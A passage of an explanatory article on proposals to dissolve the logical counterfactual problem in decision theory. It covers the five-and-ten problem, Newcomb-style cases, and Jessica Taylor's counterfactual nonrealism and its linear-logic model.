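# Proposals to dissolve the logical counterfactual problem

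## The problem the proposals reject

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. Most versions advise the agent to work out what would happen under each action, judge how good each result would be, and take the action with the best result. This advice relies on counterfactuals, which are conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts them with plain "if" statements. The plain statement "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. An agent that weighs an action it will not take seems to need counterfactuals.

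Suppose an agent is a deterministic computer program that knows its own code. Calculation alone determines which action it will return, so asking what would have happened had it acted otherwise means asking about a world in which that calculation has a different result. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation had returned an output that it does not return. Many decision theorists are realists about logical counterfactuals, meaning they think that questions about them have correct answers, which a good decision theory must find. A smaller group thinks that no such answers exist and that agents can choose well without them.

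Much of the dispute developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009.

### The robot and its program

The decision theorist Jessica Taylor illustrates the difficulty with a robot that studies physics, discovers that it is a machine, and learns that its program is A. It believes that it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had when it acted, and A returns X. The robot still wants to believe that it could have taken Y. If that belief is right, there is a possible world with the same physics and the same program in which the robot takes Y. Since the robot does whatever A returns, A must return Y in that world, on the same observations for which it actually returned X.

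There is no consistent world in which A returns Y, because the output of a deterministic program on a given input is as fixed as a sum. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare a decision function giving a different output on the same input to 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336. The robot has already computed that A returns X, so when it supposes that A returns Y, its description of the imagined world contains two statements that cannot both be true. By contrast, the world in which I strike the match is consistent, because it was logically possible for me to strike it, although philosophers disagree about which background facts (dry match, oxygen in the room) carry over into that world.

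Even a careful robot cannot use classical logic to reason about the contradictory world, because of the principle of explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. From "A returns X", the robot can infer "A returns X, or the robot receives a million dollars", since an "or" statement needs only one true half. But the robot has also supposed that A does not return X, so it must conclude that it receives a million dollars. The same reasoning proves that it receives nothing. Every claim about the payoff of Y follows, along with its denial, so the robot has no basis for comparing Y with X.

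Most of the difficulties described below come from a problem closely related to explosion. Logicians commonly read "if P then Q" as the material conditional, which means "not P, or Q" and is therefore true whenever P is false. Once it is settled that A returns X, "if A returns Y, the robot receives a million" and "if A returns Y, the robot receives nothing" are both true, but neither contains any information about what would happen if A returned Y.

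Probability runs into the same wall. A conditional expectation is the expected value of an outcome, given the supposition that an action is taken, and the usual formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the thing supposed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, point out that an agent certain it will not do A gets

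P(B | A) = P(B & A) / P(A) = 0 / 0.

If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the fraction is defined, but it may not be sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is nearly certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would give up a lot to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad for a reason unrelated to its consequences.

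### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem suggests that this puzzle matters to an agent that has yet to act, not only in hindsight. In the problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it should take the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as two short programs. The universe returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent has the code of both programs and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns x, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would naturally expect it to find no such proof.

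Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about systems that can express claims about their own proofs. It states that if one can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", one can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "there is a proof that":

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0". The argument is as follows.

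1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search reaches it, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, being a material conditional with a false "if".
3. Hence, if P has a proof, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing beyond the code of the two programs, so this conclusion is itself provable.
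4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and returns 5.

The agent makes no logical error here. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true because the agent never takes the ten. Conditionals like this one, which are provable only because the agent does not take the action they describe, are spurious counterfactuals. More thinking does not help, and neither does experience, since an agent that never takes the ten never learns what it would have gotten by taking it.

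The problem does not depend on the example's design, which makes 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this design is a slight cheat. An agent that looks for any proof about its options, shortest first, takes the 10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. But if the universe is replaced with a program that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is again a spurious one. The problem also affects agents that don't search for proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it in a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market among simulated traders. A trader can spend all its wealth on conditional contracts that make one action look worse than another. The agent then avoids that action, so the bets about it are never settled and the trader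 gets its money back for the next round.

People do not seem to have this problem. Someone sure of taking the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would mean ("I'd have to be blind!"), but the five still looks bad, so they take the ten. The formal agent takes the five because its absurd idea is about taking the ten.

### A predictor, a twin and a coin

Nobody disputes the right answer to the five-and-ten problem, but people do disagree about three other standard problems, because in each of them some other part of the world depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's action. Taylor presents all three with simple payoffs in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*.

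Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and its contents depend on a prediction made before the agent chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. If she is always right, an agent that takes only the opaque box leaves with $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both leaves with $1,000. The problem does not require a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares use one who is right 99% of the time, which gives averages of $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. The case for taking both boxes is that the $1,000,000 is already there or not there, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

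In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two computers with the same starting state and the same program must each cooperate or defect. The agent, which runs on one of them, receives 10 if its twin cooperates. It also receives 1 if it defects, whatever the twin does. But the twins run the same program on the same inputs, so they always make the same choice. The agent therefore receives 10 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect, and can never receive 11 by defecting against a cooperator or 0 by cooperating with a defector.

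In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000,000, provided he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now would cost the agent $10 and gain it nothing. But before the toss, the agent would want to be one that pays, since paying is worth $499,995 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. His original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, used stakes of $100 and $10,000 and had the predictor ask for money on tails.

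### Five rival theories

Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act with the highest conditional expectation, treating the act as news about the world. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, it updates on what it has observed, then asks what follows if the computation behind its decision returns each act in turn. Under updateless decision theory, it chooses in advance a policy, which is a function from histories of observations to actions, and then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observations. Under functional decision theory, it asks which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome.

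Wei Dai gave the first statement of updateless decision theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asked the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data, and to say how it should pick its output. Functional decision theory is a later development of the same line of thought, and the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also ranges over policies. The five theories give these answers:

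| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | take both boxes | defect | refuse |
| Evidential | take the opaque box | cooperate | refuse |
| Timeless | take the opaque box | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless | take the opaque box | cooperate | pay |
| Functional | take the opaque box | cooperate | pay |

The evidential answers assume that the agent is not already certain what it will do. Causal and evidential agents both refuse the mugger, but according to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent's earlier and later choices conflict although its goals have not changed.

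The last three rows involve logical counterfactuals. To compare cooperating with defecting, a functional agent supposes first that its decision function returns "cooperate" and then that it returns "defect". At least one of these suppositions is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

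### Solving and dissolving

A realist wants an account that takes a false statement about what some program returns and determines what else would then be true. Part of this looks easy, since if the agent's program returned "defect", an exact copy would too. The answer is less clear if the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, runs an equivalent program in another language, or bases its choice on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and how far the failure would spread. They do not claim to know, and they allow that the question may have no meaningful answer. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a diagram, supplied in advance, of how everything else depends on the function's output. They consider how an agent could work out such a diagram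 from experience to be perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Soares and Fallenstein also show what can go wrong without an account of logical counterfactuals. They describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searches for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and recommends the first policy for which it finds such a proof. Suppose the procedure is applied to a program that always returns Low, where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program never returns Medium, so by explosion one can also prove that if it returned Medium it would get 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium. A realist would say this is a wrong answer to a proper question about what would happen if the program returned something else. One could also doubt that the question is proper. Soares and Fallenstein themselves wonder whether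 a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

A solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals would supply the realist's account, whereas a dissolution argues that the demand for an account rests on a mistake and explains how agents choose without one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gave a simple example in 2018, when discussing functional decision theory. He saw no obvious reason why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the sort of agent that picks A in this problem. That claim might be true or false in the everyday way, because some possible agents do pick A. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, favours a framework that does not force an agent to consider what she takes to be impossible. Realists reply that an agent cannot choose well unless it has some way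 to tell what its other options would bring. Soares and Fallenstein, in a shorter paper, call the study of such impossible suppositions necessary.

Denying that logical counterfactuals have correct answers is therefore only part of dissolving the problem. Demski and Garrabrant consider the suggestion that counterfactuals are subjective, invented by the agent, and reply that it "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and nobody has yet said what it is. A proposal that stops at the denial doesn't explain how an agent would come to take the ten-dollar bill.

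Three questions help in judging the proposals. The first is what each one gives up, which may be an answer to one of the problems above, the ability to say that somebody else chose badly, or a familiar assumption about cause and time. The second is whether it yields an agent that one could build. It is easy to write down a decision problem with a gap where the agent goes and fill the gap with something that picks the larger sum, but Demski and Garrabrant observe that whoever draws the boundary around the gap has already solved most of the problem, and an agent inside the world has to draw that boundary itself. The third is how its proponents answer their critics. Most of these exchanges took place in forum posts and their comments, where objections came quickly and proponents sometimes changed their minds.

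## Counterfactual nonrealism

Jessica Taylor named counterfactual nonrealism in a 2020 forum post that offered it as one of two alternatives to logical counterfactuals. According to this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The agent takes a sequence of actions and receives a sequence of observations. It considers alternatives only because it does not yet know what it will do.

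The robot whose program is A does not know whether A returns X or Y until it acts, so until then both are possible for it. Once it has run A and seen X, only X is possible. The robot wanted to keep believing that it could have taken Y. The nonrealist answers that "could have" described the robot's earlier ignorance, so nobody has to describe a world in which A returns Y.

One commenter doubted that this removes the contradiction, since one of the robot's two possibilities was inconsistent all along. Taylor replied that the possibilities an agent considers may well be inconsistent, in ways it cannot discover before it has to decide. An agent that has not derived a contradiction will not use it to conclude that every payoff is both a million dollars and nothing. The view therefore relies on the agent's ignorance, and Taylor needs a reason to think that this ignorance will last until the agent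 acts.

### Why the agent cannot find out first

Her reason comes from an account of free choice that she calls critical agentialism. Most decision theories start with physics, use it to say what consequences actions have, and then define an agent as something that picks actions for their consequences. Taylor reverses the order, starting with an agent that observes and acts. She counts a claim as having a definite meaning for that agent if the agent could find it to be false.

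"If I take action A, I will then observe O" meets this standard because the agent can take A and see whether it observes O. Being able to do this is enough, so Taylor's agent can have meaningful beliefs about actions it never takes.

"I will take whatever action the function f returns" has a different problem. An agent that can compute f can also do something else, so it can never treat the statement as a law. This problem does not extend to an agent's belief that it runs on a computer C, even though C's output is also the result of a calculation. To act differently from C at time t, the agent would have to know what C does at time t, and it can learn this only by running C through step t, when it is too late to act differently.

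Suppose a much faster computer runs a copy of C and shows the agent the result early. C now observes that result, so the fast computer must produce a prediction before it has computed C's response to it. If C does the opposite of whatever prediction it sees, no prediction can be correct. Taylor concludes that free will and determinism are compatible because of limits on what the agent can know. She claims that free choice can coexist with perfect predictors, provided that the agent cannot observe predictions of its own future actions.

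### The rule and its verdicts

Taylor draws a decision rule from this picture, subjective implication decision theory. For each action, the agent considers what reward its beliefs imply if it takes that action, then takes the action with the highest implied reward. The "if" is a material conditional, which is uninformative when its first half is known to be false. The agent does not yet know which of these conditionals have a false first half, so it can still learn from them.

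In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that it runs on computer C, meaning that its observations and actions always equal C's. So if it chooses the ten-dollar bill, C does too. It also believes that C controls the hand, so if C chooses the ten, the hand will soon hold the ten, and the agent gets $10. By the same reasoning, it gets $5 if it chooses the five, so it takes the ten.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Taylor's agent believes that the twin computer, C′, will act as its own computer, C, does, because the two machines match and receive the same observations until the payoffs arrive. Cooperating therefore implies a payoff of 10 and defecting implies a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates. A causal agent defects because it imagines changing C's action while leaving C′'s action alone, which makes defecting look better by 1 whatever C′ does. Taylor's agent instead considers changing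 "my action", which it believes the actions of both computers match.

Newcomb's problem works the same way. The agent believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it will take only that box, so taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000. The argument for taking both compares the two actions with the contents of the opaque box held fixed, but the agent's beliefs rule out two of the four combinations of action and contents that this comparison uses.

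These verdicts are easy because the agent's beliefs are certain. Taylor admits that the rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge, and the ambiguity matters if the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking both boxes then guarantees $1,000 and taking only the opaque box guarantees nothing, so an agent that compared guaranteed sums would take both. It would take only the opaque box if it compared expected sums instead. Taylor later described the nonrealist as choosing the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility, which favours the second reading. But the agent then needs probabilities conditional on its own action, and a material conditional does not supply them.

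Counterfactual mugging requires a change to the set-up. The predictor's claim connects what the agent does on heads with what happens on tails. Heads and tails never both occur, so no observation could falsify the claim. Taylor therefore has the predictor write down his prediction before tossing the coin, without showing it to the agent. The agent can then believe that the prediction matches its choice if the coin lands heads, and that it receives $1,000,000 if the coin lands tails and the prediction was that it would pay.

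Once the agent sees heads, its belief about tails no longer bears on its reward. Paying implies a loss of $10 and refusing implies none, so it refuses. If it chooses before the toss, both beliefs matter. Committing to pay then implies an average gain of $499,995 and committing to refuse implies no gain, so it commits to pay. Causal and evidential agents show the same dynamic inconsistency.

A nonrealist could defend the refusal by arguing that if there is no fact about what would have happened on tails, an agent that has seen heads has no gain to weigh against its $10. Taylor instead treats the conflict between the earlier and later choices as a defect, and suggests that it might come from the assumption that an agent is a single thing with one continuous life, receiving one observation and taking one action at each step. She does not work out a replacement in the post.

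### XOR blackmail

Refusing to pay the mugger at least saves the agent $10, but in XOR blackmail the rule makes an agent hand over money for nothing. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning "one or the other but not both". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) credits the problem to Soares and Fallenstein. In their version, a researcher sends a message about a possible scandal to an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market.

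In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter if and only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. The letter explains all this, and she receives it. Yudkowsky, on the LessWrong page *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail in the usual sense. In his version, the predictor did not put the termites there.

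An agent following Taylor's rule reasons that, since the letter has come, paying implies that there are no termites and a loss of $1,000. Refusing implies termites and a loss of $1,000,000. So it pays. Both implications are true. The trouble shows when one looks at the kind of agent that pays and the kind that refuses, with and without termites:

| | Agent that pays if it gets the letter | Agent that refuses |
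|---|---|---|
| No termites | letter comes, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses nothing |
| Termites | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter comes, loses $1,000,000 |

The agent's disposition determines when the letter arrives but does not affect the termites. If the chance of termites is p, an agent that pays loses (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than one that refuses.

Taylor first wrote that her rule gave different verdicts from evidential decision theory. A commenter saw no difference on the problems she had discussed and asked what the rule would do in this one. She answered that it would pay, and she edited the post to note the similarity. She added that she was no longer sure how evidential and timeless decision theory differ, except that an evidential agent has trouble when it is already sure of its own action.

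The similarity exposes her rule to an old complaint, the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 charge that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports the charge, and they offer another case that needs no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and green 90% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

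If John does not pay, a red light makes torture 90% likely. If he does pay, he may have rigged the light he sees, so it is weaker evidence and torture looks less likely. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, even though paying does not affect the coin. The authors admit that their argument relies on a disputed view of how to assign probabilities after memory loss.

The recommendation Taylor's rule gives John depends on how the ambiguity about partial knowledge is resolved. An agent that compares expected rewards pays, as the evidential agent does. An agent that compares guaranteed rewards keeps the dollar, because paying guarantees nothing about the coin, but it still pays in XOR blackmail, because the implications there are certain.

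An agent following functional decision theory does not pay in XOR blackmail, because the theory uses a distinction that Taylor's rule lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares separate things that depend on the output of the agent's decision function, such as an accurate prediction, from things that merely correlate with it, such as a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. The letter depends on the agent's decision, but the termites do not. This distinction requires logical counterfactuals, which the nonrealist says have no correct answers. Paying in XOR blackmail is thus one consequence of giving them up.

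### The happy dance

The agent does badly in both counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail because it doesn't settle on a whole policy before it sees the coin or the letter. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, argued in the comments on Taylor's 2020 post that Taylor's material conditionals are unsuited to choosing a policy in advance. Like Taylor, he had recently moved somewhat away from nonrealism.

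His objection relies on an earlier discussion of updateless agents. In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) pointed out that such an agent does not want to update on its observations but does want to suppose that it takes a given action on a given observation, so it needs a way to express "I do this if I see that". The obvious candidate is the material conditional "either I do not see that, or I do this".

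*The Happy Dance Problem*, Demski's follow-up to Garrabrant's post, shows what goes wrong. An agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can either do a happy dance or not. It finds dancing embarrassing. No money is worth $0, money without a dance is worth $1,000, and money with a dance is worth $900. The agent starts with these probabilities:

- no money: 0.5
- money and no dance: 0.1
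- money and a dance: 0.4

If the agent adopts the policy "if I get the money, I dance", it removes the one outcome that conflicts with this policy, getting the money without dancing, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The probability of getting the money and dancing becomes 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.444, and the policy is worth $400. If the agent instead adopts the policy of not dancing, it removes the outcome of getting the money and dancing. The probability of getting the money without dancing becomes 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.167, and the policy is worth about $167. The agent therefore decides to dance.

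The answer is wrong, since dancing costs $100 and doesn't help the agent get the money. The error comes from the material conditional, which is true in every case where the agent gets no money. Supposing "if I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the cases where the agent gets the money and dances. Because the agent expected to dance, those are most of the cases where it gets the money, so refusing to dance appears to make getting the money less likely.

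Garrabrant proposed leaving the chance of money alone and changing only the probability of dancing given the money, setting it to one or zero. That gives the right answer about the dance but fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where the box is transparent and the predictor fills it only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. In that problem, the agent's policy should affect the chance of money. The probabilities could be the same in both problems, so an agent that knows only the probabilities cannot tell them apart.

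Demski's post proposes a repair and credits it to Garrabrant. The agent uses statements about what its code does on each input, which can be true even if it never receives that input. If dancing on seeing the money is unconnected to getting the money, the chance of money stays at one half whichever policy the agent supposes, so not dancing is worth $500 and dancing $450. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the code, so the policy and the money are connected, and the agent leaves the $1,000. But statements about inputs the agent did not receive are still counterfactuals, and the post does not explain how an agent would learn their correlations with everything else.

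A reader of that post asked why an agent that chooses policies well would ever expect to dance 80% of the time when it gets the money. Demski called this a serious issue with the example and tried several defences, the best of which changes the numbers. If the agent is almost certain that it will dance when it gets the money, refusing looks like a way to guarantee that no money comes, so it dances and its expectation proves correct. Expecting not to dance is self-confirming in the same way. The agent could pick the better of the two expectations, but Demski argued that this already requires more than a probability distribution over actions and outcomes. The problem therefore remains, although it is more complicated than the original numbers suggest.

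Taylor replied that her agent does not face the problem. By the time it considers dancing, it has seen the money and updated on it, as timeless decision theory requires, so it compares $1,000 with $900 and does not dance. Demski agreed that once an agent has updated on an observation, "if I see this, I act thus" adds nothing to "I act thus". The difference matters only for updateless agents. Taylor's defence succeeds for the rule as she stated it, but it depends on updating first, which is also why her agent refuses the mugger and pays the termite predictor. Demski's case shows that she cannot correct those verdicts just by applying the same conditionals to policies.

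### Does a program already contain counterfactuals?

Demski anticipated another solution, in which the agent supposes that its program, viewed as a function, returns a certain action on a certain observation, instead of supposing "if I see this, I act thus". He thought this worked but was close to giving up nonrealism, because a function specifies what the agent would do on observations it never receives.

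Taylor answered that such a statement is a plain conditional, like the first of the two sentences about Oswald, and not a counterfactual. Demski was not satisfied and proposed a test, under which a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. He applied it to a counterfactual mugging in which the agent has seen heads, the predictor asks for money only on tails, and the agent is waiting to learn whether it will receive the prize. The material conditional "if tails, I pay" is true because the coin did not land tails, and the conditional probability of paying given tails is undefined. But "my program returns 'pay' on tails" can still be true or false, so by this test it is a real counterfactual, and someone who relies on it is a realist about counterfactuals.

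Taylor next replied that when the observation is a sensory input, what the program returns on that input is an ordinary logical fact, like the result of a sum that nobody has yet done. She was trying to avoid only logical counterfactuals, not the causal interpretation of programs. She agreed that Demski had a point when the observation is itself a logical fact, such as a digit of pi. Demski accepted that her reply got around his problem, but he still thought the happy dance showed that the material conditional was the wrong thing to suppose. He preferred conditional probabilities, which he would treat as basic rather than as ratios.

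Taylor is right that asking what a fixed program returns on an input it did not receive involves no contradiction. A predictor who runs the program on "tails" gets a definite answer. A contradiction arises only when one holds both the program and the input fixed and supposes a different output. But the reply also narrows the view. Taylor now allows facts about what a program does in situations that never occur, although "There is no fact about what would have happened" sounds like a claim about all alternatives. She rejects only facts about a different output in the same situation.

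### Defying proofs

The verdict on the five-and-ten problem relied on the assumption that the agent's beliefs came directly from the description of the situation. An agent that reasons about its own code can prove the spurious conditional that taking the ten yields nothing, and so take the five. Subjective implication decision theory does not prevent this. Taylor realised this after writing her post and added a note that her rule is very similar to proof-based versions of updateless decision theory, which have the same problem.

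Her remedy is what decision theorists call playing chicken with the universe. If the agent ever proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If the agent can prove only true statements, it can never prove that it will not take the ten, because finding such a proof would make it take the ten, and the proved statement would be false.

This also blocks the spurious conditional, provided that the agent searches long enough. Suppose the agent proved that taking the ten yields nothing. It can easily prove from the universe's code that taking the ten yields 10. Together, the two results prove that it does not take the ten, and no such proof exists. So the agent never proves the spurious conditional, and it correctly compares 5 with 10.

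The remedy suits nonrealism because it protects the agent's uncertainty about itself, which is where the nonrealist locates all alternatives. Oddly, though, an agent with this rule must be prepared to do something disastrous if it ever proves that it won't. An agent whose proofs are sound will never prove this, but one with a flaw in its reasoning could, and would then do the disastrous thing. Taylor told Demski that nonrealism probably needs a rule of this kind, and agreed that Demski's puzzle Troll Bridge, which punishes such behaviour, is a problem for it.

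### Judging another agent's choice

Even with this rule, the agent's conditionals are informative only while it is uncertain about its action. Once it knows what it did, every conditional about the other actions is vacuously true. After the robot has run A and seen X, it can no longer ask what Y would have led to, only remember what it used to believe about Y.

An observer with more computing power may work out that an agent will take the five before the agent acts. For the observer, "if it takes the ten, it gets 10" and "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both true, and neither is a reason to call taking the five a bad choice. For the agent, which has not yet decided, the two statements seem to conflict. Taylor describes this as a kind of relativism that makes "global accounting" difficult, since two agents with different knowledge will disagree about the conditionals they would use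 to assess a choice.

One commenter replied that the relativism is not serious because the agent that knows more is more right. But in this case the extra knowledge leaves the observer with nothing to compare. The observer could instead ask whether the action was best according to what the agent believed at the time. That test fails an agent that ignores its own beliefs, but it passes one that took the five after proving that the ten would yield nothing. That agent followed its beliefs, and its belief about the ten was true as a material conditional.

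An observer can still give a different program the same choice between two bills and see it take the ten. This compares what two programs actually do, so it needs no impossible world. It doesn't show what the original agent should have done with the program it had, which is the question people usually mean when they call a choice a mistake. That question is central to Gary Drescher's account of choice, which Taylor contrasts with her own. For him, a deterministic machine makes choices if one can sensibly ask whether another action would have served its goals better. When Taylor published counterfactual nonrealism, she already preferred the alternative she published with it, the view that an agent with a different policy would have had different source code. She thought this view solved the accounting problem and removed the conflict between earlier and later choices.

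Another commenter disputed the idea that the agent's perspective is as valid as an outsider's. If a predictor can foresee an action, the commenter argued, the action is determined, and the agent's sense of an open choice is an illusion. The outsider's knowledge overrides the agent's feeling, just as somebody who feels like a million dollars isn't a millionaire without a million in the bank. Taylor compared the two perspectives to reference frames in special relativity, where observers can disagree about how fast something is moving without either being wrong. She said that before she wrote her post, it had not been determined whether she would write it, and afterwards it had. Each belief was true from her perspective at the time she held it.

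The commenter answered that determinism is a claim about the whole universe. If it is true, the post was already determined before Taylor wrote it, and her earlier belief was false. Relativity makes speed relative to an observer, but it does not make everything relative, and the speed of light is the same for all observers. Taylor then restated her example, saying that the post had "already happened" at the later time but not at the earlier one. She also argued that every outside view is the view of some observer at some time and place, and that nobody had found a contradiction in her account. The commenter pointed out that consistency does not make a theory true.

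The commenter has the stronger argument here. Any determinist accepts that the post had happened by one date and not by an earlier one, so the restated example does not support the claim that determinism itself depends on perspective. But Taylor's decision rule requires only the weaker claim that an agent cannot have the predictor's knowledge of its action while it is choosing, and the argument about running computer C supports this even if the whole future is fixed. An agent in that position still has a use for its conditionals, but an observer who already knows the outcome does not, and the appeal to perspectives gives that observer no other way to judge the choice.

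## Nonrealism modelled in linear logic

Taylor's nonrealist agent regards two actions as open while believing that a particular program determines which one it takes. To show that these beliefs are compatible, Taylor later wrote a formal model of the five-and-ten problem in linear logic.

In classical logic, one can reuse a premise. After deriving B from A and "if A then B", one still has A. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats statements as resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that deriving B from A consumes A. One can freely copy or ignore a statement, as in classical logic, only if it carries a special mark.

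Taylor's example is a vending machine:

- $1 → CandyBar
- $1 → Gumball

The arrow means giving up what is on the left to get what is on the right. Someone with a single dollar can use either rule but not both. Taylor noticed that decisions have the same structure, since an agent that takes the ten-dollar bill can no longer take the five.

### The model

The simplest version has four basic statements: Start (the agent is at the beginning of the problem), End (it is at the end), $5 and $10 (it has that sum). It has two actions:

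- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10

The symbol ⊗ means "and", in the sense of having both things at once. The agent tries to prove "Start → End ⊗ $X" for the highest X it can. TakeTen proves it for X = 10, and if the logic is consistent, no proof gives a higher X. The proof also serves as a plan, because proofs correspond to programs under the Curry-Howard isomorphism. Running a proof that uses TakeTen means taking the ten-dollar bill.

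Taylor calls this version utterly trivial, because the agent has no source code in it. Her second version adds a machine M and writes Ret(M, x) for "M returns x". Each action now also produces a token that records it, and two new rules connect the tokens to M:

- TakeFive: Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
- TakeTen: Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
- MachineFive: ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
- MachineTen: ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")

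The last two rules express the agent's belief that its source code is M. The tokens and the facts about M are classical, so the agent can copy or discard them. The plan for the ten-dollar bill goes as follows.

1. Start. The agent supposes that it is at the beginning.
2. End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen. This follows by TakeTen, which uses up Start.
3. End ⊗ $10 ⊗ Ret(M, "Ten"). This follows by MachineTen.
4. End ⊗ $10. The agent discards the fact about M.
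5. Start → End ⊗ $10. This summarises steps 1 to 4.

The same steps with TakeFive give Start → End ⊗ $5, so the agent prefers the first plan.

Step 3 makes no difference here, but it matters when the payoff depends on what some machine returns. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin also runs M, so an agent that learns from its own action what M returns also learns what its twin does. The agent could not reason this way if facts about M were used up like dollars. Demski pointed out that in Newcomb's problem the fact "my program returns 'one box'" has to be used twice, in the predictor's reasoning and in the agent's physical choice. Taylor's model avoids this difficulty only because it treats M's output classically.

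### One starting state, two proofs

Taylor separates the logic from its proof system, the set of rules for building proofs. In the logic, only one of the two actions can run. A statement of what happens under both would require two copies of Start, and the agent has only one. So the logic contains no fact about what would have happened under the other action. But the proof system lets the agent build either proof. By reasoning about the proof system, the agent can conclude that TakeFive would yield $5, that TakeTen would yield $10, and that it can run only one of them.

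She compares the logic to a territory and the proof system to a map of it. The map leaves open more possibilities than can come about in the territory, and counterfactuals are part of the map.

The contrast is less sharp than she suggests, because linear logic has a second kind of "and". The formula A & B means that one can have A or have B, whichever one picks. According to the encyclopedia's rule for this symbol, if the same premises are enough to prove A and also enough to prove B, they are enough to prove A & B. So in the simpler version of the model one can prove

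Start → (End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10),

although one cannot prove it with ⊗ in place of &. The logic can therefore express both options without any help from the proof system. This does little damage to nonrealism. Whoever has A & B must pick one and never gets the other, so the formula describes a choice that is still open. It gives no account of an action not taken once the choice is over.

### Keeping the machine's answer out of reach

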